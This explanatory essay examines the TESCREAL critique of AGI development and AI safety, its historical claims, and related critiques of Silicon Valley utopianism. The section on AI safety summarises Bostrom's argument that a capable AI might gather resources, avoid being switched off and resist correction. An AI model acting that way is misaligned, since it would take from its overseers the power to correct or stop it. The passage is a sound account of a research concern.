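# TESCREAL and the critique of AI safety's ideological roots

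## The seven movements and the field of AI safety

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres introduced the term in 2023 and set out the idea in full in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They use it to explain why technology companies are spending so much to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people at most mental work. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, summarizes the thesis on a web page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. DAIR argues that the values behind the pursuit of AGI have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and that the prejudices of that tradition remain widespread among the people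 pursuing AGI. It also accuses these people of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability, so the critique extends to AI safety, the field of research on preventing severe harm from advanced AI.

### The movements

Transhumanists hold that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, including death. Brennan's essay against the acronym, *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives indefinitely long lives, echolocation and a genius's gift for mathematics as examples of what they hope for. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but the modern movement formed decades later, largely in California and around Max More, a philosopher who had moved there from Britain. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* traces the name to his own 1990 essay, which described the aim as carrying the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human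 form through science and technology. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+. Bostrom recalls in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) that they wanted an academically respectable movement, without the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in its earlier gatherings.

Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, and a very optimistic one. More and Tom Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and their Extropy Institute later ran conferences and a busy email list. They meant "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Principles* (More 1998) defines it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and lists seven principles, including perpetual progress, self-transformation and rational thinking. The movement's politics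 were libertarian at first, but More later softened them, replacing an early principle of "spontaneous order" with one of "open society". The Institute has since closed.

Singularitarians look forward to a technological singularity, usually meaning the arrival of intelligence greater than ours and the upheaval that would follow. The statistician I. J. Good gave the standard argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for it in a 1993 essay.

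According to LessWrong's *Singularitarianism*, a writer known as Mark Plus coined the movement's name, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, later narrowed its meaning. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, reserves it for people who think creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who work to bring it about, which excludes those who merely expect it. In July 2000 he and others set up the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *The Plan to Singularity*, from the same period, gave a target date of 2010. Most outsiders met the idea through the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) extrapolates from exponential trends in computing to a singularity in 2045. Kurzweil also calls himself a singularitarian but has not adopted Yudkowsky's principles.

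The cosmism in the acronym is the modern kind, and its main text is *A Cosmist Manifesto* (Goertzel, 2010). Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", describes cosmism as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. He adapts ten convictions from a fellow futurist, Giulio Prisco, including that humans will merge with technology, copy their minds into computers, spread to the stars and eventually resurrect the dead by scientific means. Goertzel admits that he picked the name "basically for lack of a better one". The name first belonged to the Russian cosmists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, such as the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Nikolai Fedorov, an Orthodox Christian who taught that humanity had a duty to resurrect everyone who had ever died. Goertzel finds their views congenial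 but largely sets the details aside, having started instead from science fiction, Buddhism and AI.

Rationalism here is the outlook of an internet community whose members try to reason better by studying cognitive biases (systematic errors in judgement) and by treating beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence comes in. It has little to do with the rationalism of Descartes. The community grew up around the blog Overcoming Bias from 2006 and then LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded in 2009. His long series of essays, the Sequences, is the closest thing the community has to a founding text. Many rationalists live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the danger of superintelligent AI has been one of their main subjects from the start.

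Effective altruists use evidence and reason to work out how people can do the most good with their money or careers. In 2009, the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement took the name "effective altruism" in 2011. Peter Singer's arguments about the duty to help the distant poor strongly influenced the movement, and global health remains a major cause, alongside farm animal welfare, pandemics and AI.

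Longtermism is the youngest of the seven. MacAskill proposed the word in 2017 for an idea already current among effective altruists, and he defended it at book length in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). His definition, which appears in The Conversation's *Longtermism*, is that positively affecting the long-run future is "a key moral priority of our time". A stronger version, which he developed with the philosopher Hilary Greaves, holds that it is *the* key priority. A good deal of criticism aimed at longtermists in general applies only to the strong version. People also conflate longtermism with transhumanism, as a sceptic of longtermism complains in *Why haven't we seen a promising longtermist intervention yet?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. But someone could care a great deal about the distant future and still want the people living then to be ordinary humans.

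### Some terms

AGI has no settled definition, and Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* presents this as the first oddity of the whole enterprise. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while others mean a system with the full range of human mental abilities. The older contrast was with narrow AI, such as the program in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* that finds the quickest route between two points and is useless for anything else. Language models have blurred that contrast, since a single model can now translate, write software and do mathematics. Gebru and Torres prefer systems with a stated task. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), their objection to AGI begins with its undefined applications.

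A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, with capacities far beyond ours. Max More imagines posthumans free of disease and ageing, with much greater intelligence and a wide choice of bodies. They might also live as software. Most transhumanists think a mind depends on the right pattern of activity and could run on something other than a brain.

Bostrom introduced the modern concept of existential risk in 2002, covering any outcome that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. A world dictatorship that never ended could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. The clause about potential connects the concept to transhumanism. Torres told Sirius (2023), in *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that existential risk originally meant anything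 that might prevent a posthuman civilisation. The 2002 definition itself does not mention posthumans, but Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes and described three of them in terms of posthumanity, for instance as a future in which humans survive but never become posthuman.

Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing across everyone who ever lives. Ten billion people at wellbeing level 8 make a total of 80 billion, while a hundred billion people at level 1 make 100 billion, so the theory ranks the second world higher even though everyone in it is much worse off. It also implies that creating an extra happy person is good in itself, even if no existing person benefits. Many philosophers reject this, some because they think an outcome can only be better if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

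Sums of this kind give startling answers when the future might be very large. In a passage that Sirius reproduces, Bostrom assumes a 1% chance that the future could hold 10⁵² digital lives, and asks what it would be worth to cut existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. That is a reduction of 10⁻²⁰, so the expected gain is 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom's own figure, a hundred billion times a billion lives, is only 10²⁰, so if anything he understates the result.) A longtermist does not have to accept total utilitarianism, and may worry about extinction simply because it would kill everyone now alive, but the enormous numbers come from counting possible people in this way.

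Eugenics is the attempt to improve the inherited qualities of a population by influencing who has children. Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, and in the following decades many governments adopted eugenic policies, often using force. American authorities sterilised some 64,000 people against their will between 1907 and 1963, according to *A History of Transhumanist Thought*. The Nazi programme led to mass murder. "Liberal eugenics" is a much later term for the view that parents may choose their children's genetic traits, provided that the state does not coerce them. People disagree about whether this view should share a name with the older movement.

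### AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety researchers worry that people might use a capable model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Their more distinctive fear is loss of control, in which a very capable system pursues a goal its designers never intended and resists their attempts to correct it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the best-known case for this fear. He argues that high intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a clever machine need not have decent aims. He also argues that almost any final goal would give a machine reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, even if it had no malice toward humans, because both would help it achieve that goal.

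Yudkowsky had reached a similar worry earlier, although his first ambition was to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He recalls once being sure that a superintelligence would be ethical in a recognisable way, with something like kindness and love. By the 2001 revision of the *Principles* he was no longer sure, and he described a future in which superintelligences have no particular reason to be fond of us and break humanity up "into spare atoms". Over the next few years the Singularity Institute went from trying to hasten the Singularity to trying to make it safe. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and for about a decade these two small organisations and the people around them produced much of the writing on the subject.

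The field also has roots that owe nothing to either man. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. In 2013 machine-learning researchers found that they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice, and a large technical literature on unreliable neural networks followed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, came to the subject late, after careers outside all seven movements. In 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, thinks such fears are misplaced.

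Most daily AI safety work is less dramatic than the arguments behind it. Researchers train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, study how the models work internally (interpretability), test new models for hazardous abilities, and build monitors to detect misbehavior. Others write policy on questions such as what a company should have to prove before it releases a model.

AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that AI systems are already doing to particular people, such as discrimination, surveillance, and the exploitation of the workers who label data. In the well-known paper *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. This harm is measurable and its victims are identifiable,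 whereas safety researchers often reason about systems that do not exist yet. Ethics researchers are also more inclined to ask who profits from a system and whether anyone should build it at all. Both groups want companies to test and document their models, and some people work on both sets of problems, but the two communities have different founders and intellectual heroes, and relations between them are often poor.

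### Gebru and Torres

Gebru grew up in Ethiopia, earned a doctorate at Stanford and co-founded Black in AI, a network for Black researchers in the field. At Google she co-led the ethical AI team. In 2020 she, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the environmental cost of large language models, the biases in their training data and the ease with which readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December 2020 the company announced that it had accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. A year later she started DAIR to study AI independently of the large technology companies.

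Torres, who uses the pronoun "they", is a former transhumanist and longtermist. They told Sirius that they encountered transhumanism in the mid-2000s and attacked it in their second published paper. They then decided that the technologies were inevitable and opposition was pointless, so it made sense to join the transhumanists and help the project go well. Torres spent years studying existential risk as a longtermist and wrote an introduction to the subject, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017). They recall arguing with colleagues who expected AGI to solve climate change and so, in Torres's view, took it too lightly. By 2021 Torres was publishing fierce attacks on longtermism. They developed the criticism further in *Human Extinction* (2023), a history of how people have thought about the end of humanity.

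Their opponents accept much of this history. They dispute whether seven movements with different aims and members form a single whole, how much of eugenics survives in any of them, and whether bad origins would count against an idea. The two sides also disagree on factual questions about what people in these communities believe and do today, and how much money and political power they have.

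## What Gebru and Torres argue

Torres was criticizing longtermism, mostly on moral grounds, two years before the term TESCREAL appeared. Gebru's later criticism focused more on the link between eugenics and AI. Their joint paper combines the two.

### Torres's essays of 2021

Torres published two long essays in 2021. *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* appeared in the magazine Current Affairs in July, and *Against longtermism* followed in Aeon in October. In the Aeon essay, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

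The Current Affairs essay begins with climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a large donor to research on existential risk, had said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a "runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself. Torres attributes this attitude to longtermism. If what matters most is humanity's long-term potential, then a disaster from which civilisation eventually recovers is a small loss, even if it kills many people. In Torres's example, you can either lift a billion people out of extreme poverty or benefit 0.00000000001% of the 10²³ people who, by Bostrom's estimate, could exist if humans colonised the Virgo Supercluster. That percentage is ten billion people, so anyone who simply counts beneficiaries should choose them over the billion poor.

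Much of the essay's force comes from quotation. Bostrom described the world wars, the Black Death and other catastrophes as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", tragic for the people affected but of little consequence for humanity's long-run prospects. Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later oversaw grants to Bostrom's institute, wrote in a 2013 dissertation that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that rich countries innovate more, so the benefits of saving someone there spread further. He did not say that the lives themselves were worth more. Torres finds the conclusion appalling anyway, partly because colonialism helped make the poor countries poor.

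At least one of the quotations is misleading. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three, and four", but leaves out the start of the sentence, which limits the claim to "standard utilitarians". Torres thus presents Bostrom's conclusion about what a moral theory implies as Bostrom's instructions to everyone.

Torres's deepest worry is violence. If the future could hold astronomical value, people might excuse almost anything done to protect it, and Torres writes that longtermism has "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Torres is arguing by analogy with earlier utopian movements. In a 2023 online discussion with Gebru, which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalled reading about such movements that had turned violent and noticing that many of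 them combined a vision of paradise with roughly utilitarian reasoning. Torres left longtermism partly for this reason, and also because they had begun to read scholars who were not white men and had found the arguments in population ethics weaker than they had hoped. Longtermists themselves have committed no such violence, so the analogy is a warning about where their reasoning could lead.

### From the essays to the acronym

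Gebru told the same audience that she had disliked effective altruism since first hearing of it more than ten years earlier. It seemed to her to make people's problems abstract. Then an acquaintance came back from an effective altruism conference where the venture capitalist Peter Thiel had given the keynote. The acquaintance told her that even a minute chance of a hostile superintelligence mattered more than anything else, because so many people might live in the future. She thought this was ridiculous, but such people were on the fringe of AI research and she could avoid them. By 2023 they were founding and funding some of the most important companies in her field, and she felt that they were preventing her from doing her job. She approached Torres about writing a paper on how eugenic thought had influenced the pursuit of AGI.

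The acronym solved a problem with the draft. Each time they introduced an influential person they had to list the movements that he belonged to, and Torres says this became "unmanageable". Their standard example is Bostrom, whom Torres connects to all seven:

- He is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, and anticipates the singularity.
- He is a close colleague of Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist.
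- He has close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and his institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- He is one of the founders of longtermism.

This list mixes Bostrom's beliefs with his associations. For example, having Goertzel as a colleague does not make Bostrom a cosmist.

Torres proposed forming the acronym from the first letter of each movement, in roughly the order in which the movements appeared. They explained it in a Twitter thread in March 2023, and at length that June in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. The academic paper, "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", came out in *First Monday* in April 2024. According to Jaiswal's summary, Gebru and Torres used writings by leading figures in the push for AGI, investigative reporting on organisations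 and their money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These are good sources for what prominent people said and whom they paid, but poor ones for how many researchers share a belief.

### The argument step by step

The paper covers a lot of ground, but its main argument is fairly simple:

1. AGI has no agreed definition and no particular job to do, so nobody can test it properly for safety. (Empirical)
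2. AI researchers nevertheless treat building it as a goal that needs no defence. (Empirical)
3. The goal comes from the seven movements. (Historical)
4. The seven movements descend from first-wave eugenics, the movement that Galton began, by way of transhumanism. (Historical)
5. The racism, ableism and other prejudices of the eugenicists remain widespread in the seven movements. (Empirical)
6. The systems that companies build on the way to AGI harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and talk of "safety" helps the companies to escape responsibility. (Empirical, with a moral judgement about which harms deserve attention)
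7. Researchers should therefore build systems with a defined purpose instead. (Moral)

Someone could accept Gebru and Torres's conclusion without believing any of their history of eugenics. If nobody can test AGI for safety and the attempt to build it is already hurting people, that is a reason to stop. Gebru and Torres use the history to explain why building AGI is so often "an unquestioned goal". They ask that question in the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, after saying that undefined systems cannot be appropriately tested.

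Engineers normally test a product against a specification, which states what the product should do and under what conditions. A machine meant to do any task in any setting has no such specification. Globaia's guide gives the paper's example of Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve mathematics problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. Developers can and do test general models for particular dangers, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon, but passing those tests is little evidence of how it will behave in uses that nobody thought to try.

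**The unquestioned goal.** *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a position paper, partly supports the claim that AGI is the field's unquestioned goal. It describes human-level intelligence as a guiding aim of the field, but also reports that researchers disagree about what AGI is, what risks it carries and whether claims about it are scientific, so plenty of people do question the goal. It also cites the 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and others for the workshop that launched AI as a field. The ambition to build machines that think like people is therefore more than thirty years older than the Extropy Institute, and the modern movements cannot have invented it.

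People in the TESCREAL movements may well have revived the goal of human-level AI, which many researchers had given up for narrower problems after early promises failed. Globaia's timeline, which follows the paper, continues from 2007, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin edited the first book on AGI. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term, co-founded DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, in 2010. DeepMind's founders got early money from Tallinn and from Thiel, whom they approached after that year's Singularity Summit. In 2015, Elon Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and others pledged a billion dollars to start OpenAI. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. It raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist whom a jury later convicted of fraud.

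This is the best evidence in the paper for a causal link. It shows that people in or near these movements founded the first AGI companies and funded them when few other investors were interested. It shows much less about why Microsoft and Google later spent far larger sums.

**Descent from eugenics.** Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. First-wave eugenicists could change a population only by influencing who had children, which took many generations. The second wave took shape by the 1990s, when genetic engineering had made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres put transhumanism in the second wave but trace it to members of the first, above all Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In Torres's telling, Huxley and others asked why anyone should stop at perfecting the human stock when humanity could go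 beyond itself altogether.

Gebru says she had expected the link between eugenics and AGI to be subtle. After reading Goertzel, who wrote of wanting a "transhuman AGI", she now calls it "direct". The link is direct in the sense that Goertzel wants AGI for transhumanist reasons, but whether transhumanism counts as eugenics depends on what it inherited from people like Huxley.

**Persisting prejudice.** The paper relies on statements by prominent people, including a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list in the 1990s. Gebru and Torres add that several figures have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, and that members of these communities are preoccupied with IQ. Torres says that once you look for such attitudes "they sort of pop up everywhere". A search of this kind can show that some influential members hold these attitudes, but showing that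 the attitudes are "widespread" would require surveying other members too.

Gebru and Torres are most concrete about present harms. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and some said the work had left them "mentally scarred". LAION-5B, a set of five billion images used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it. The technology chief of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said the company had lost investors who thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the large models did badly in those languages.

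These harms are real, but they do not all stem from the seven movements. Galactica was made by Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, LeCun, dismisses the fear of extinction. A German non-profit assembled LAION-5B. Firms that wanted only a popular product would also have had reasons to hire cheap labour and collect images carelessly.

**The language of safety.** Gebru and Torres argue that when companies describe their software as if it were a person that thinks or feels, people pay less attention to the companies' own decisions. They also argue that presenting the pursuit of AGI as a safety problem lets companies call themselves "AI safety" organisations while they release unsafe products. They quote the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who was asked about present-day harms such as biometric surveillance and replied that once humans are extinct "all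 these other issues cease to even matter".

Gebru also told the Truthdig audience that Hinton, when asked about her concerns on CNN, had called them minuscule compared with his own. Hinton had actually said, more mildly, that they were not as "existentially serious" as the prospect of machines taking over. Her objection is still understandable, because she had lost her job at Google after raising concerns about language models, and a famous former colleague was now telling a large audience that a different danger was more serious.

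### Why these seven

According to Jaiswal, the paper lists four things that the movements share. The first is a common ancestry in eugenics, together with communities that overlap today. The second is eschatology, a theological term for beliefs about the end of the world, which Gebru and Torres use for the expectation that AGI will bring either paradise or doom. The third is discriminatory attitudes, and the fourth is influence, especially among technology billionaires. Influence is a good reason to study the movements, but it looks out of place in this list because movements can be influential without having anything else in common.

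In the June 2023 article, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of TESCREAL and treats extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it. Rationalism follows, in Torres's account, because building utopia would take many clever people, so it makes sense to train them to think better. Effective altruism is what happens when rationalists turn to ethics. Torres calls longtermism the "galaxy brain", slang for grandiose reasoning, because it joins the technological hopes to a moral theory. If the future could contain 10⁵⁸ digital people, creating them can seem more urgent than helping the 1.3 billion people who live in poverty today.

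This account fits the first four movements better than the others. Ord and MacAskill started from global poverty and owed more to Singer than to LessWrong. Gebru seems to have recognised this difficulty. At the Truthdig event she said that the "REAL" half of the acronym need not be transhumanist, and suggested that the movements shared a utilitarian wish to maximise something. Torres replied that utilitarianism had been very influential throughout, but that one could be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian.

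The June article is also somewhat loose about who counts as a "TESCREAList." Early on, the term means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, but later it means anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. An effective altruist who accepts longtermism but has no wish to become posthuman fits only the second definition, and probably wouldn't think they share a worldview with Kurzweil.

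Torres uses the bundle to explain why some of its members are racing to build AGI while others urge them to stop. Yudkowsky thinks that AGI built under present conditions would kill everyone, and has called for governments to be ready to bomb data centres that break an international ban. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who once put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, considers the risk very low and AI development a moral obligation. Torres says that the two men want much the same future, with radical abundance and space settlements, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to prevent it. That fits what both have written. It also explains how a former enthusiast like Yudkowsky could become so frightened of AGI without giving up his hopes for it.

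But this explanation can be too easy to apply. Gebru calls Musk "super consistent" because, she says, he predicts an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading AI company and then starts his own. She said he announced xAI the day after signing the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. He actually announced it more than three months later, but he had registered the company before the letter appeared, which supports her case better than the date she gave. Musk may well be acting in self-interest. Even so, if building AGI and campaigning against it both count as evidence of the same ideology, it is unclear what would count as evidence against that explanation.

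People who fear AGI but never wanted the utopia are one possible test of the argument. Gebru says neither Hinton nor Bengio belonged to the bundle. She thinks deep-learning researchers merged with the movements when they joined companies like DeepMind and OpenAI, and she attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Tegmark. Bengio has said that ChatGPT's abilities changed his mind. If he is right about his own reasons, a person can come to fear AGI by looking at the technology.

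### Limits of the claim

Gebru and Torres's claim concerns the worldviews that drive the race to build AGI, not whether everyone who works on it is a transhumanist or an effective altruist. They accept that many researchers don't realize how close they are to these ideas. Torres adds that Microsoft and Google are "of course driven by the profit motive", but considers the ideologies an equally important part of the explanation. Torres also concedes that not every TESCREAList holds the community's most radical views, but thinks the most influential members often do. Gebru and Torres reject longtermism but still care about the future. Torres cares about the climate and nuclear waste that later generations will inherit, but sees no duty to fill the universe with as many people as possible.

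These concessions make the thesis more plausible but harder to test. Nobody disputes that ideology played some part in the founding of DeepMind or OpenAI. But to say that ideology is as important as profit, one would need some idea of what the companies would have done without the ideology, which the paper's sources cannot easily provide.

Torres has since restated the case in a reference entry for Oxford University Press, *TESCREAL*. The entry adds nineteenth-century Russian cosmism to the movement's roots, although Torres said in 2023 that they and Gebru were really concerned with Goertzel's modern version of cosmism. It also presents the framework as a criticism of the "root causes" of the AGI race, in contrast to work on consequences such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. Torres now describes the movement's reasoning more simply: utopia is probably impossible without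 AGI, so humanity must build it as quickly as possible while making sure that its builders can control it. That is a fair description of what some laboratory founders have said, but not of the views of Yudkowsky, who wants them to stop.

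## Other critiques of Silicon Valley utopianism

Other critics have described much the same outlook as Gebru and Torres, mostly without using the acronym and in one case decades before it was coined. They largely agree about what is wrong with the outlook, but not about where it came from or how much it matters.

### The Californian ideology

*The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) argues that the heirs of the 1960s hippies and of their conservative opponents came to share a faith in computers. In 1969 Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, had sent armed police to clear hippie protesters out of People's Park in Berkeley, and one man died. The hippies who liked technology had read Marshall McLuhan, and they expected electronic media to weaken governments and corporations by letting everyone speak as equals. Conservatives such as Newt Gingrich expected technology to produce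 a free market. Both groups could avoid specifying which kind of freedom they meant as long as they agreed that computers would bring freedom and that the state should not interfere.

The mixture appealed most to skilled technology workers, whom Barbrook and Cameron call the "virtual class". They were well paid and had considerable control over their working day, but they were on fixed-term contracts and couldn't risk opposing the market.

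The story they told about themselves left out public money. For its first twenty years the internet depended almost entirely on the American government, and the defence budget subsidised one generation of computers after another. Public money also built California's irrigation, highways and universities. (Another of the essay's examples, the £17,470 that the British government spent on Charles Babbage's Difference Engine, is less happy, since Babbage never finished it.)

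The story also left out race. Enthusiasts promised a "Jeffersonian democracy" online, but Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that Jefferson owned nearly 200 people. They thought the virtual class similarly depended on poorly paid workers, many of them black or Hispanic, who assembled the chips and looked after its children. They also read the search for artificial intelligence as a wish for a slave who would never rebel.

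Barbrook and Cameron's essay already describes the Extropians as a "cult" that hopes to leave the body behind. Gebru and Torres trace that hope to eugenics, while Barbrook and Cameron explain it by class, as a fantasy in which social privilege finally brings immortality. Barbrook and Cameron's evidence is thin for such a broad claim. Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that he and Cameron were too busy setting up a master's course to do research in the Bay Area, and worked from books, magazines and the internet. Still, Andreessen, a prominent investor, recognises what they described. Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well*, quotes him telling the New York Times that the Californian ideology "was real and correct".

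### Technological salvation

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in cosmology, covers nearly the same people as Gebru and Torres in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He calls their outlook the "ideology of technological salvation". *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of the book, quotes its summary of the programme: "align the AI, avert the apocalypse, and technology will handle the rest". For Becker, then, AI safety is part of the ideology, because everything else depends on aligning the AI, which means getting it to pursue the aims people intend. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book in 2025 predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone, Becker reviewed it in The Atlantic under the headline "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying".

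Becker uses arithmetic to attack the hope of endless growth. Energy use that rises by 3% a year doubles about every 23 years. Humanity now uses roughly 20 trillion watts. At that growth rate, about 300 years from now it would need all the sunlight that strikes the Earth, and in a little over 1,000 years it would need the Sun's entire output. Becker told Hendrix (2025), in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, that many of the people he writes about miss this point. Some do not, including Holden Karnofsky, who made a similar calculation in 2021, when he helped to run effective altruism's largest funder, and concluded that the present period of rapid growth must be brief and very unusual.

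Becker is more persuasive about climate change. He cites Altman's suggestion that we build a superintelligence and ask it for three things that would solve the problem. Becker replies that most of the technology already exists but political agreement is missing, and that a machine could impose it only by taking over the world. But I think he separates technology from politics too sharply, since cheaper clean energy also makes agreement easier.

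His claim that Ord and MacAskill are out of step with mainstream science on the effects of extreme warming is less well supported. In the discussion under the Effective Altruism Forum post *More Everything Forever a new book critique of EA*, one participant checked the book's notes and found a philosopher's review and an article by Torres rather than a survey of climate scientists. Nobody in the discussion could point to a survey that would settle the matter.

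The futurist David Wood accepts Becker's portrait of the billionaires but not his conclusions about AI. In *The most dangerous book about AI ever written*, Wood (2025) complains that Becker expects a superintelligence to require a complete copy of the human brain, which is still far beyond us. Engineers instead train neural networks that acquire abilities nobody specified in detail. Wood has the stronger argument on this point, because AI has kept improving quickly without anyone copying a brain.

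### Science fiction as a plan

Charles Stross, a British science fiction writer, puts some of the blame on his own profession. In a 2023 article for Scientific American, he argued that billionaires were spending their fortunes on things they had read about as teenagers, such as Musk's Mars colony and the metaverse, which Mark Zuckerberg took from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Stross uses the TESCREAL acronym, but he adds another source for these ideas. He says science fiction writers are entertainers who need to earn a living and constantly reuse one another's ideas, so the genre has kept many assumptions from the era of John W. Campbell, an influential magazine editor with racist views. Barbrook and Cameron had noticed something similar in Asimov and Heinlein, whose futures were full of space traders and other rugged individualists.

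James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied that it is good for billionaires to dream of a science-fiction future, and that the men Stross criticised had already done a great deal for progress. SpaceX's reusable rockets, which made it much cheaper to reach orbit, are evidence for his view. But a novel that inspires a useful rocket may still be a poor guide to how people should live on Mars. Stories about rebellious machines are also as old as science fiction, so Stross's argument gives some reason to distrust both fears of AI and hopes for it, though it cannot show that either is mistaken.

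### Escape

Douglas Rushkoff, an American media theorist, based his critique on a meeting with five very rich men, mostly from hedge funds. They paid him to talk about the future of technology, then asked him where to shelter from the collapse of society. One had nearly finished a bunker and wanted to know how he could keep control of his guards once money was worthless. The men considered putting collars on the guards or replacing them with robots. Rushkoff described the meeting in *How tech's richest plan to save themselves after the apocalypse* (The Guardian, 2018), where he complained that the future had become "a predestined scenario we bet on with our venture capital". In his book *Survival of the Richest* (2022), he calls this attitude "The Mindset", a belief that with enough money and technology the winners can escape the damage they do to everyone else. The five financiers are a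 small sample, and they were not building AI.

Gil Durán, a journalist and former political press secretary, makes a more political charge in *The Nerd Reich* (2026). He told Hendrix (2026), in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'*, that the book is about "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who think they are destined to use cryptocurrency and AI to end democracy and nation states. He has also written about Próspera, a privately run city in Honduras, and the "network state", Balaji Srinivasan's proposal that online communities should buy land and eventually win recognition as countries. The idea of leaving democratic government behind has roots in neoreaction, an anti-democratic current of online thought. Durán relies largely on what the billionaires have said in manifestos and podcasts, which is good evidence that some rich men want to leave democratic government behind but weaker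 evidence that they share a plan.

Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor describe a wider alliance in *End Times Fascism* (2026), which grew out of an essay they wrote for The Guardian in 2025. They argue that technology billionaires, Christians awaiting the Rapture and nationalists who want a fortified homeland all expect some kind of collapse, and all plan to save only their own. Earlier fascists promised their followers a golden age after the violence, but Klein and Taylor think the new ones have largely given up on a shared future. They point to luxury bunkers, private cities and the deportation of migrants. These groups clearly support some of the same politicians, but those who want their own city-states are likely to clash with nationalists who want a stronger America.

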